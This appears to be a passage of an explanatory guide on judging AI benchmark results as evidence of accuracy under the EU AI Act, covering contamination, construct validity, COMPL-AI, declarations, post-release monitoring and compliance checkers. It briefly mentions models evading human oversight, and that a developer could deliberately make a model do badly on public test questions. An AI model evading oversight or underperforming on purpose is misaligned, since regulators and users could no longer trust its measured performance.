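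An average over many subjects hides weak spots. If a model scores 90% in 56 subjects and 60% in a 57th, its equally weighted average is still 89.5%. Results by subject would reveal this weakness, but they wouldn't show whether the program serves self-employed applicants worse than employees, because exam questions include no data about applicants.

The test questions or their answers may also have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Eriksson and colleagues report that in 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on programming problems from the competition website Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems added later. Developers often don't document this risk. In a 2024 study of 30 models, only nine came with a report on the overlap between training and test data.

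Some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. Hobbhahn and colleagues list incorrect labels among MMLU's problems. If 40 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, a model that always chooses the right answer scores 96%. A model that scores 99% must have given at least 30 of the wrong answers. Those matches may come from a common misconception that the people who wrote the key also held, but an auditor should also suspect contamination.

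Saturation matters less for the law than for research. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the highest achievable score, which may be below 100% if some labels are wrong. A saturated benchmark can no longer rank the best models, but if the law only sets a pass mark, it would be a good result for every product to reach 99% on a relevant test. The test would still be too imprecise for a use that needs 99.9% accuracy, because wrong labels could account for most of the remaining errors.

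Like classification accuracy, a benchmark percentage does not reflect which mistakes do more harm. Two versions of the housing program could both score 90% on 1,000 decisions, even if one wrongly denies benefits to 80 people and the other to 20.

Finally, many benchmark results come without a confidence interval. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 well-known language-model benchmarks, of which no more than ten involved repeated evaluations or reported statistical significance, and only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. The uncertainty can be large, especially when a benchmark is shortened. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest saving money by using a 50-task subset of SWE-Bench-verified, a programming benchmark. A model that completes 35 of the 50 tasks scores 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. This interval applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark,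 not to the work of a housing office.

### Construct validity

A benchmark can have correct answers and thousands of new questions and still measure the wrong property. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. An image model described by Eriksson and colleagues seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays very accurately, but it was recognising the chest drains used to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. The original score would therefore have misled a hospital that wanted to find untreated patients.

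*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews how 445 articles from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences handle construct validity. It warns that a weak link between a benchmark's tasks and the property they are meant to represent can lead to unsupported scientific claims and badly founded policy. It proposes a checklist for benchmark designers. The checklist is also useful to auditors, because designers should be able to define the property and explain why the tasks represent it.

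It isn't always clear what a benchmark measures. Eriksson and colleagues cite a close study of four benchmarks for fairness in language models, all of which left contested terms such as "stereotype" undefined. "Truthful" is ambiguous too, although accuracy seems easier to define than fairness. It could mean that a model knows many facts, that it doesn't repeat popular myths, or that it admits when it is unsure. A benefits office may need only a model that admits when it is unsure, if the program can look up the facts.

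Social scientists have two checks for this problem. Convergent validity requires tests of the same property to give similar results, and discriminant validity requires tests of different properties to give results that can differ. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues discuss earlier research that found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, correlate closely with general capability. Without the second check, a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety.

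This correlation is less of a problem for a claim about accuracy, because a more capable model may well give more accurate answers. But it does mean that high scores on five closely related benchmarks are not five independent pieces of evidence.

### Two attempts to map benchmarks to the Act

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to turn the whole Act into tests for language models. Its researchers, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, started with six ethical principles in the Act's recitals. They derived technical requirements from these principles and the Act's articles, matched existing benchmarks to the requirements, and tested 12 models.

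For robustness, COMPL-AI cites Article 15 of the EU AI Act and measures how MMLU results change when questions contain spelling errors, dialect or different wording. It also uses passages in which a small edit changes the right answer, so a model that ignores every small edit fails. For accuracy, it relies on the duty in Article 13 to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. It places this duty under "Capabilities, Performance, and Limitations", which it measures with general tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and programming. None of these tests represents a product's intended purpose, and COMPL-AI deliberately assesses the model in isolation.

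Every result runs from 0 to 1, and the overall score is a simple average. Two of the 12 models show what the average hides:

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Transparency | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 0.98 | 0.98 |
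| Overall | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The models are 43 points apart on robustness and safety but only 12 points apart overall. The near-perfect privacy scores are not reassuring either. Every model got full marks for protecting users' personal data because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them. The researchers found no suitable benchmark for explainability or corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome). Guldimann and colleagues say their scores can't establish compliance without concrete standards to compare them with.

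ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI* page describes a second version of the project, still in progress, with harder benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. The new version is partly meant to replace tests that have become saturated or contaminated. It also grades some multiple-choice tests on the model's full written answer instead of the probabilities the model gives to each option. The developers therefore warn against comparing scores between versions, even on the same benchmark. A provider that cites a COMPL-AI result should state which version it used.

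*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked which legal concerns existing test questions covered, the reverse of COMPL-AI, which started with the law and looked for tests. It took its categories from the code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that may contribute to systemic risk. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to these categories. On 597 questions that experts had also labelled, the model's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

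On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question can belong to several categories. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

The 61.6% is weak evidence that even factual accuracy is well covered, because more than four-fifths of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. Only 738 came from TruthfulQA, whose designers wrote its questions to provoke false answers. Prandi and colleagues also found no systematic test of whether a model gives the same answer on another day or after a small change to the input. Article 15 requires consistent performance, so this gap affects high-risk systems as well.

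The gaps partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. The six do not include SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluation that the researchers' own survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the finding that only 17 questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons doesn't show that developers neglect the subject. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations, but argue that these are not part of standardised public accountability. Their conclusion that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own is well supported. They recommend combining benchmarks with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to make the model misbehave and monitoring of the model in use.

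### Why benchmarks are still worth using

A public benchmark makes it harder for providers who assess their own systems to favour themselves, because they did not write the questions and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. An in-house test on real housing cases is more relevant, but outsiders may never see the questions.

Benchmarks are also cheap to run. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive for routine regulatory use if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days. A small company could therefore compare several models before it builds anything. The results indicate what competing models can do, which helps a provider that has to take account of the state of the art.

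A low benchmark score can be more informative than a high one. A model that often misunderstands short passages in a reading test will probably misread tenancy agreements too, whereas a high score shows only that the model has one ability the job requires. Benchmarks are therefore better for ruling out unsuitable models than for approving finished products.

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the Joint Research Centre but do not speak for the Commission, reviewed about 100 studies that criticize benchmarks. They want benchmarks to meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as the models they test, and do not conclude that regulators should abandon them.

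### Which gaps better design can close

| Gap | Can design close it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Mostly | Experts recheck the answers and publish corrections |
| No interval | Yes | Testers repeat runs and publish the result for every question |
| Contamination | For a time | Designers add new questions and keep some secret |
| Saturation | For a time | Designers replace questions that have become too easy |
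| Hidden groups | Partly | Designers label cases by language, region or type of applicant |
| No error costs | Partly | Testers report each kind of error, and the provider adds the weights |
| Model instead of system | Partly | Providers run the questions through the finished product |
| General tasks | Only by narrowing the benchmark | A public body builds a test for one use, such as housing benefit |

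MMLU-Pro fixes some of MMLU's problems, but it is still an exam. Its labels are better, and it has ten answer options instead of four, so pure guessing earns about 10% instead of 25%.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret makes them harder to leak, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend public questions when developers test their own models, with an optional hidden set for the authority. A large gap between the results on the two sets would suggest that the developer had trained the model on the public questions or deliberately made it do badly on them.

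They also recommend reviewing the set of benchmarks every six months, because scores can rise quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scored 8% on the full set in the benchmark's early 2025 paper, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in November 2026. But frequent replacement of benchmarks makes it harder to tell whether a product has become less accurate. To check for this, a provider could keep using an old, private set of questions even after it has become too easy to rank new models.

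### Accepting, supplementing or rejecting a result

An auditor can reach a decision in five steps:

1. Write the test specification for the product first, then mark which of its entries the benchmark result might support.
2. Check that the result comes from the same model version and settings as the product, and find out whether the tester used the finished product or the model alone.
3. Read a random sample of about 50 questions with someone who does the work, and ask whether they resemble real cases and whether the scoring counts the right things as errors.
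4. Look for contamination and wrong answers, for example by comparing results on old and new questions and having experts check part of the key.
5. Obtain the result for each question and recalculate the figures by group and type of error, with confidence intervals.

The auditor should accept the result for any entry on which it passes all the relevant steps. A set of anonymised housing applications with checked answers, run through the finished program, could pass them all. If the result is sound but covers only part of an entry, the provider should add its own test. If the questions have leaked, the version is wrong or the task is different, the auditor should reject the result for that entry, because more data can't fix these problems, though the result may still support a smaller claim.

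AA-Omniscience v1.1, a 2026 test of factual questions, is a plausible benchmark for the housing program. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong. Suppose the program runs on this model and the company cites the result as evidence that the program's answers are accurate.

| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1. Entry it might support | How often the program gives staff a false answer |
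| 2. Version and system | The same model, but without the company's database or instructions |
| 3. Task and errors | General factual questions, not housing rules applied to an applicant's documents |
| 4. Contamination and key | The company has to ask how the benchmark's makers protect and check the questions; at 79%, the test is not saturated |
| 5. Groups and interval | No results for types of applicant; an interval would cover only similar questions |

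The auditor should reject the result as evidence of the program's error rate because of steps 2 and 3. The 12% could be too high, because the program can look up rules that the model doesn't remember, or too low, because the program can also retrieve the wrong rules. The test also leaves out questions that most models can answer, which helps to distinguish between strong models but makes the 12% a poor estimate of errors in ordinary use.

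The result can still help the company choose a model if it adjusts the net score of 67 to reflect how harmful it considers a wrong answer. If it considers a wrong answer nine times as bad as a right answer is good, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while a model that declines every question gets 0. Claude might have declined more often if its instructions had stated that penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most 4% of all questions incorrectly, since its "hallucination rate" of 4% is a percentage of only the questions it did not get right. The company might prefer Gemini to the overall leader, unless Gemini declines so often that staff stop using the program.

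The company needs its own test to measure the error rate. It could draw 600 questions at random from past cases, have two experienced benefits officers agree on the answers, and put the questions to the finished program. If 18 answers were wrong, the error rate would be 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.9% to 4.7%. The company could then cite that result as evidence of accuracy and use AA-Omniscience only to explain its choice of model.

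## Declaring the results and checking them after release

A provider has to explain even sound test results to people who did not see the test, and then check whether the results still hold after release. Suppose a company sells a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher if the patient may be in cardiac arrest. The program runs on another company's general-purpose speech model. It would be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that classify emergency calls. In its brochure, the company describes the program as "98% accurate".

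### What to write down, and for whom

The AI Act requires two documents for different readers, one of which is the instructions for use, written for the deployer (here an ambulance service). Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must give the level of accuracy the deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups. Article 15(3) repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics.

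The technical file described in Annex IV is for the authorities and contains the evidence behind the declaration. The provider must prepare it before release and keep it up to date. An auditor should be able to trace any figure in the instructions to the test that produced it.

In the United States, the FDA publishes summaries of most devices it authorises. Its 2025 draft guidance suggests that manufacturers include a model card, which briefly describes a model's purpose, performance, risks and development in a fixed order. The card is voluntary. The draft includes a completed example for a fictional program that screens for "Disease X" using recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The example lists a sensitivity of 84% (95% interval 82.9% to 85%) and a positive predictive value of 55.3% (95% interval 54.1% to 56.4%).

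The summary around the card restates these rates as numbers of patients. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the program finds 168 of the 200 and wrongly flags 136 of the other 800. A doctor can use those numbers to plan follow-up appointments without knowing what a predictive value is.

The example card is weaker on patient groups. It omits the results by group, which appear elsewhere in the summary. It includes a warning that only 10% of patients were under 40, although that is about 2,500 people. It has no such warning about American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who made up 1.3% of the sample and for whom sensitivity was 81.6%, the lowest of any racial group. If a fifth of them had the disease, that figure is based on about 65 cases, and its confidence interval would run from roughly 70% to 89%.

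### Rewriting "98% accurate"

The company tested its program on all 50,000 medical calls that four control rooms received over six months. In 500 of them, the patient was in cardiac arrest. The program flagged 475 of those calls and raised 975 false alarms. It classified 98% of all calls correctly, compared with 99% for a program that never flagged a call.

A useful declaration of the same results might look like this:

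| Entry | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Task | Alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest within the first minute of a call; does not replace the dispatcher's own questions |
| Population | All Dutch-language medical calls to four control rooms over six months: 50,000 calls, 500 of them cardiac arrests |
| Metrics and 95% intervals | Sensitivity 95% (93% to 97%); positive predictive value 33% (30% to 35%) |
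| In numbers of calls | Out of 10,000 calls, 100 concern a cardiac arrest; the program finds 95, misses 5 and raises 195 false alarms |
| Weakest group | Callers who speak Dutch as a second language: 51 of 60 arrests found, or 85% (74% to 92%) |
| Known failures | Misses more arrests when the caller is not beside the patient, or mistakes gasping for breathing; not tested in other languages |
| Version | Program 2.3 with the speech model version used in the test |

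The ambulance service can act on each of these entries. It can tell dispatchers that two out of three alerts will be false, and that the lack of an alert is less informative when the caller struggles with Dutch. A service in a region where many people call in Turkish or Polish would know to ask for another test before buying.

### The accuracy paradox

Even a correct figure might do harm if it makes people too trusting. Li, Yi and Chen called a broader version of this problem the "accuracy paradox" in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) and developed it in a journal article, *Accuracy paradox* (2026). They write about large language models, but their argument about trust would apply to the call program too. As measured accuracy rises, users take a good average as a sign that each answer is reliable. They check fewer answers, so the remaining errors are more likely to cause harm.

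Li and colleagues cite evidence for parts of this argument, including an experiment on overreliance on AI and research in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI put less effort into critical thinking. They also cite an MIT study of 54 people, in which those who wrote with a language model showed lower brain connectivity and felt less ownership of their work. But that study compared writing with and without AI, and did not test whether a more accurate model, or a published accuracy figure, changes how carefully people check.

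The conclusion that higher accuracy can increase total harm therefore rests mainly on reasoning. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 3%. If users used to overlook a fifth of the errors, 2% of all answers were wrong and unnoticed. For that share to rise, users would now have to overlook more than two-thirds of the errors. That could happen with dispatchers who hear hundreds of correct answers in a row, but it would be a large change in behaviour, and someone would have to measure whether it occurs.

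Withholding the figures would probably make matters worse. Dispatchers would still judge the program by its brochure or by how confident it sounds, and Li and colleagues themselves consider the fluent, confident style of language models a cause of misplaced trust. Buyers could not compare products, and nobody outside the company could tell whether performance had fallen. According to the recital on transparency at artificialintelligenceact.eu, deployers should be able to understand a system's strengths and limitations, which is hard without numbers.

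Li and colleagues accept that developers should improve accuracy, and want regulators to add other safeguards, such as models that express uncertainty. They don't propose secrecy, and their argument is most persuasive against declaring only a single headline figure. The company could test this by showing some dispatchers "98% accurate" and others the full declaration, then playing both groups recorded calls in which the program misses an arrest. If the second group notices more of the missed arrests, the longer declaration is worth the space.

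### Finding out whether the figures still hold

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider judge whether the system still complies with requirements such as Article 15. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, three months before the rules begin to apply to listed uses. A manufacturer that already monitors a product under another EU product law, such as the device rules, may add the AI Act's elements to its existing plan if the protection is equivalent.

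The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that follow its most common route to market, though it can require one for new types of device or as a condition of approval. Its draft guidance says a good plan should look for changes in patients or in how common a disease is, shifts in the input data, corrupted records, and changes in how people use the device. The agency also warns that users are less likely to notice a decline in performance when the process is highly automated, or when one professional sees a prediction and another treats the patient later.

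#### Getting the right answers

Monitoring accuracy requires data on true outcomes, which often arrive late or not at all. When the call program raises an alert, the ambulance crew can usually report within the hour whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. If the program misses a cardiac arrest and the dispatcher does not send an ambulance, the case may appear only in a hospital or death record weeks later, with no link to the call.

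For some systems, the outcome can never be observed. An employer, for example, can't know how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job. The provider of a recruitment program can instead have experienced recruiters review a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the program's ranking.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare misses. If the call program's sensitivity fell to 90%, reviewers who listened to 1,000 unflagged calls would expect to find only one missed arrest. Reviewers can find these misses more efficiently by starting from ambulance and hospital records of cardiac arrests and checking which of those calls the program flagged. A smaller random sample is still useful for finding mistakes that leave no record, such as alerts that arrive too late to help.

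#### A fall that nobody notices

Suppose a control room receives 2,000 medical calls a month, 20 of them about cardiac arrests. At a sensitivity of 95%, the program misses one arrest in an average month. If its sensitivity falls to 90%, it misses two, but classification accuracy only slips from 98% to 97.95% and alerts only fall from about 58 a month to 57, changes too small to attract attention.

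The company could set an alarm based on the number of missed arrests in a month. A sensitive alarm detects the fall sooner but also goes off more often when nothing has changed. These figures assume that the true outcome of every call is known by the end of the month:

| Alarm rule | False alarms at 95% sensitivity | Average time to detect a fall to 90% | Chance that the fall is still undetected after six months |
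|---|---|---|---|
| One control room, 4 or more misses | One every 5 years | 7.5 months | 42% |
| One control room, 3 or more misses | One every 13 months | 3 months | 10% |
| Ten control rooms together, 18 or more misses | One every 7 years | 1.4 months | Less than 0.1% |

Under the first rule, the control room would have about seven or eight more missed arrests before the alarm went off. Pooling ten control rooms works much better because it supplies 200 arrests a month. But if the program gets worse in only one of them, perhaps because of a new telephone system, the pooled total rises only from ten misses to about eleven, and the alarm probably won't go off. The company should therefore use both a pooled alarm and local ones.

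In the FDA's example card, the software calculates its performance every six months and emails the hospital and the manufacturer if the result is outside the expected range. Six months is a reasonable interval for collecting enough cases, but a drop in performance that begins just after one calculation could go undetected for almost six months. The card also describes a one-month trial at each new hospital before the hospital uses the software on all its patients, which can catch local problems earlier.

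#### Drift alarms

Engineers can also monitor things they can measure immediately, such as call length, background noise, the mix of languages and the share of calls that the program flags. A sudden change in these can reveal a problem weeks before the outcomes arrive. It is only a hint, since the callers may change without making the program less accurate. The program can also get worse while the calls stay the same.

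If the company checks 20 such measures every day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will get about six false alarms a month and may soon stop reading the alarms. The monitoring plan should state how many false alarms to expect, who investigates each alarm and how quickly.

### When a changed system needs new evidence

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file are not substantial modifications.

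Adding stroke detection to the call program changes its intended purpose, so the company needs a new assessment. Changing the colour of the alert probably doesn't require one, unless dispatchers start to overlook the alert. Retraining on new calls falls between these cases. The company is in a much better position if its original file described the retraining, the test each new version must pass and the groups the test covers.

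The FDA has a more developed procedure for planned changes, called a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new submission for each. The agency issued a new version of this guidance in August 2025, which also covers labelling and the modifications that still require a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the recommendations as nonbinding.

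Under both systems, a manufacturer benefits from deciding in advance how it will test a change. But the FDA examines the plan before anyone uses it, while under the AI Act the provider of the call program would assess its own plan.

#### When the supplier changes the model

The supplier of the speech model could release an update without telling the company. The Act's definition of a substantial modification does not depend on who makes the change, so an update that reduced sensitivity below the declared level might count as one. Even if it did not, the declared figures would come from a version the ambulance service no longer uses.

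For example, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot that advises on the AI Act classified an AI system as prohibited when using GPT-4o, and correctly classified it as high-risk when using GPT-5 with the same prompt. But a company that had tested the chatbot with one model would have learned little about its answers with the other.

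The company should require notice of updates and, if the supplier allows it, keep using a fixed version until it has tested the next one. If data protection law permits, it can also keep the 500 recorded cardiac arrest calls from its test and run them through the program every night. If the share of cardiac arrests detected fell from 95% to 90%, the program would miss about 25 more of these calls, and the company could see this by the next morning. Outcomes from one control room might take months to reveal the same fall. The recordings can't reveal changes in the callers, so the company still needs the monthly alarms.

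### Whether a compliance checker can replace the evidence

Online compliance checkers offer small companies a quick way to see how the Act applies to them. Most ask questions about a system and produce a report. Tao and colleagues found 45 of them and selected 12 that were public, fairly popular, based on the final text of the Act and able to make an assessment. They checked which of 18 articles each covered. They also ran six invented cases, from a spam filter to software that screens CVs, through the eight checkers that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports.

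Ten of the 12 checkers covered the articles on prohibited and high-risk systems, but only four, two chatbots and two technical tools, covered Article 15. One of the tools was COMPL-AI, the set of benchmarks for language models. None of the eight questionnaires covered Article 15, including the European Commission's own. A company could learn from a questionnaire that its system is high-risk without reading anything about how accurate the system has to be.

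The reports were often vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedging word such as "may". Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 (76%) were not instructions that a user could carry out. If statements of legal duties also count as useful guidance, the share of unhelpful sentences falls to 15%. These counts are rough measures of quality, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, because some legal uncertainty is real and many checkers are intended only to classify a system.

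The study's most important finding for an auditor is that no checker tested whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. Some reports include a compliance score, which a checker may have calculated entirely from the company's own answers. Such a report can help a company find the relevant articles, but it contains no measurement of the product.

### What an auditor should ask

| Question about the file | Fault it can reveal |
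|---|---|
| Do the test cases match the use described in the instructions and the advertising? | The company sells the system for a use it has not tested |
| Is the pass mark dated before the results? | The company chose a pass mark that it knew the system would meet |
| Can someone recalculate the declared figures from the result for each case? | Rejected or missing cases have dropped out of the total |
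| How many true cases support the sensitivity figure, overall and in the weakest group? | A high percentage rests on a handful of people |
| Who decided the right answers, and had they seen the system's output? | The answer key repeats the system's mistakes |
| Did the tester use the finished product, in the version now on sale? | The evidence belongs to the model alone or to an old version |
| Who chose the disturbances for the robustness tests, and from what data? | The tests leave out a common fault, such as a bad telephone line |
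| What does the system do beyond its stated limits? | It gives confident answers where it should decline |
| How does the provider learn about cases the system missed? | Monitoring covers only the alerts, so sensitivity is unknown |
| How long would a five-point fall in sensitivity go undetected? | The alarm is too weak for rare cases |
| What happened after the last three alarms? | Nobody investigates them |
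| How would the provider find out that a supplier had changed its model? | The declared figures may no longer apply |
| Which documents contain measurements, and which only contain the company's own answers? | A compliance checker's report has taken the place of a test |
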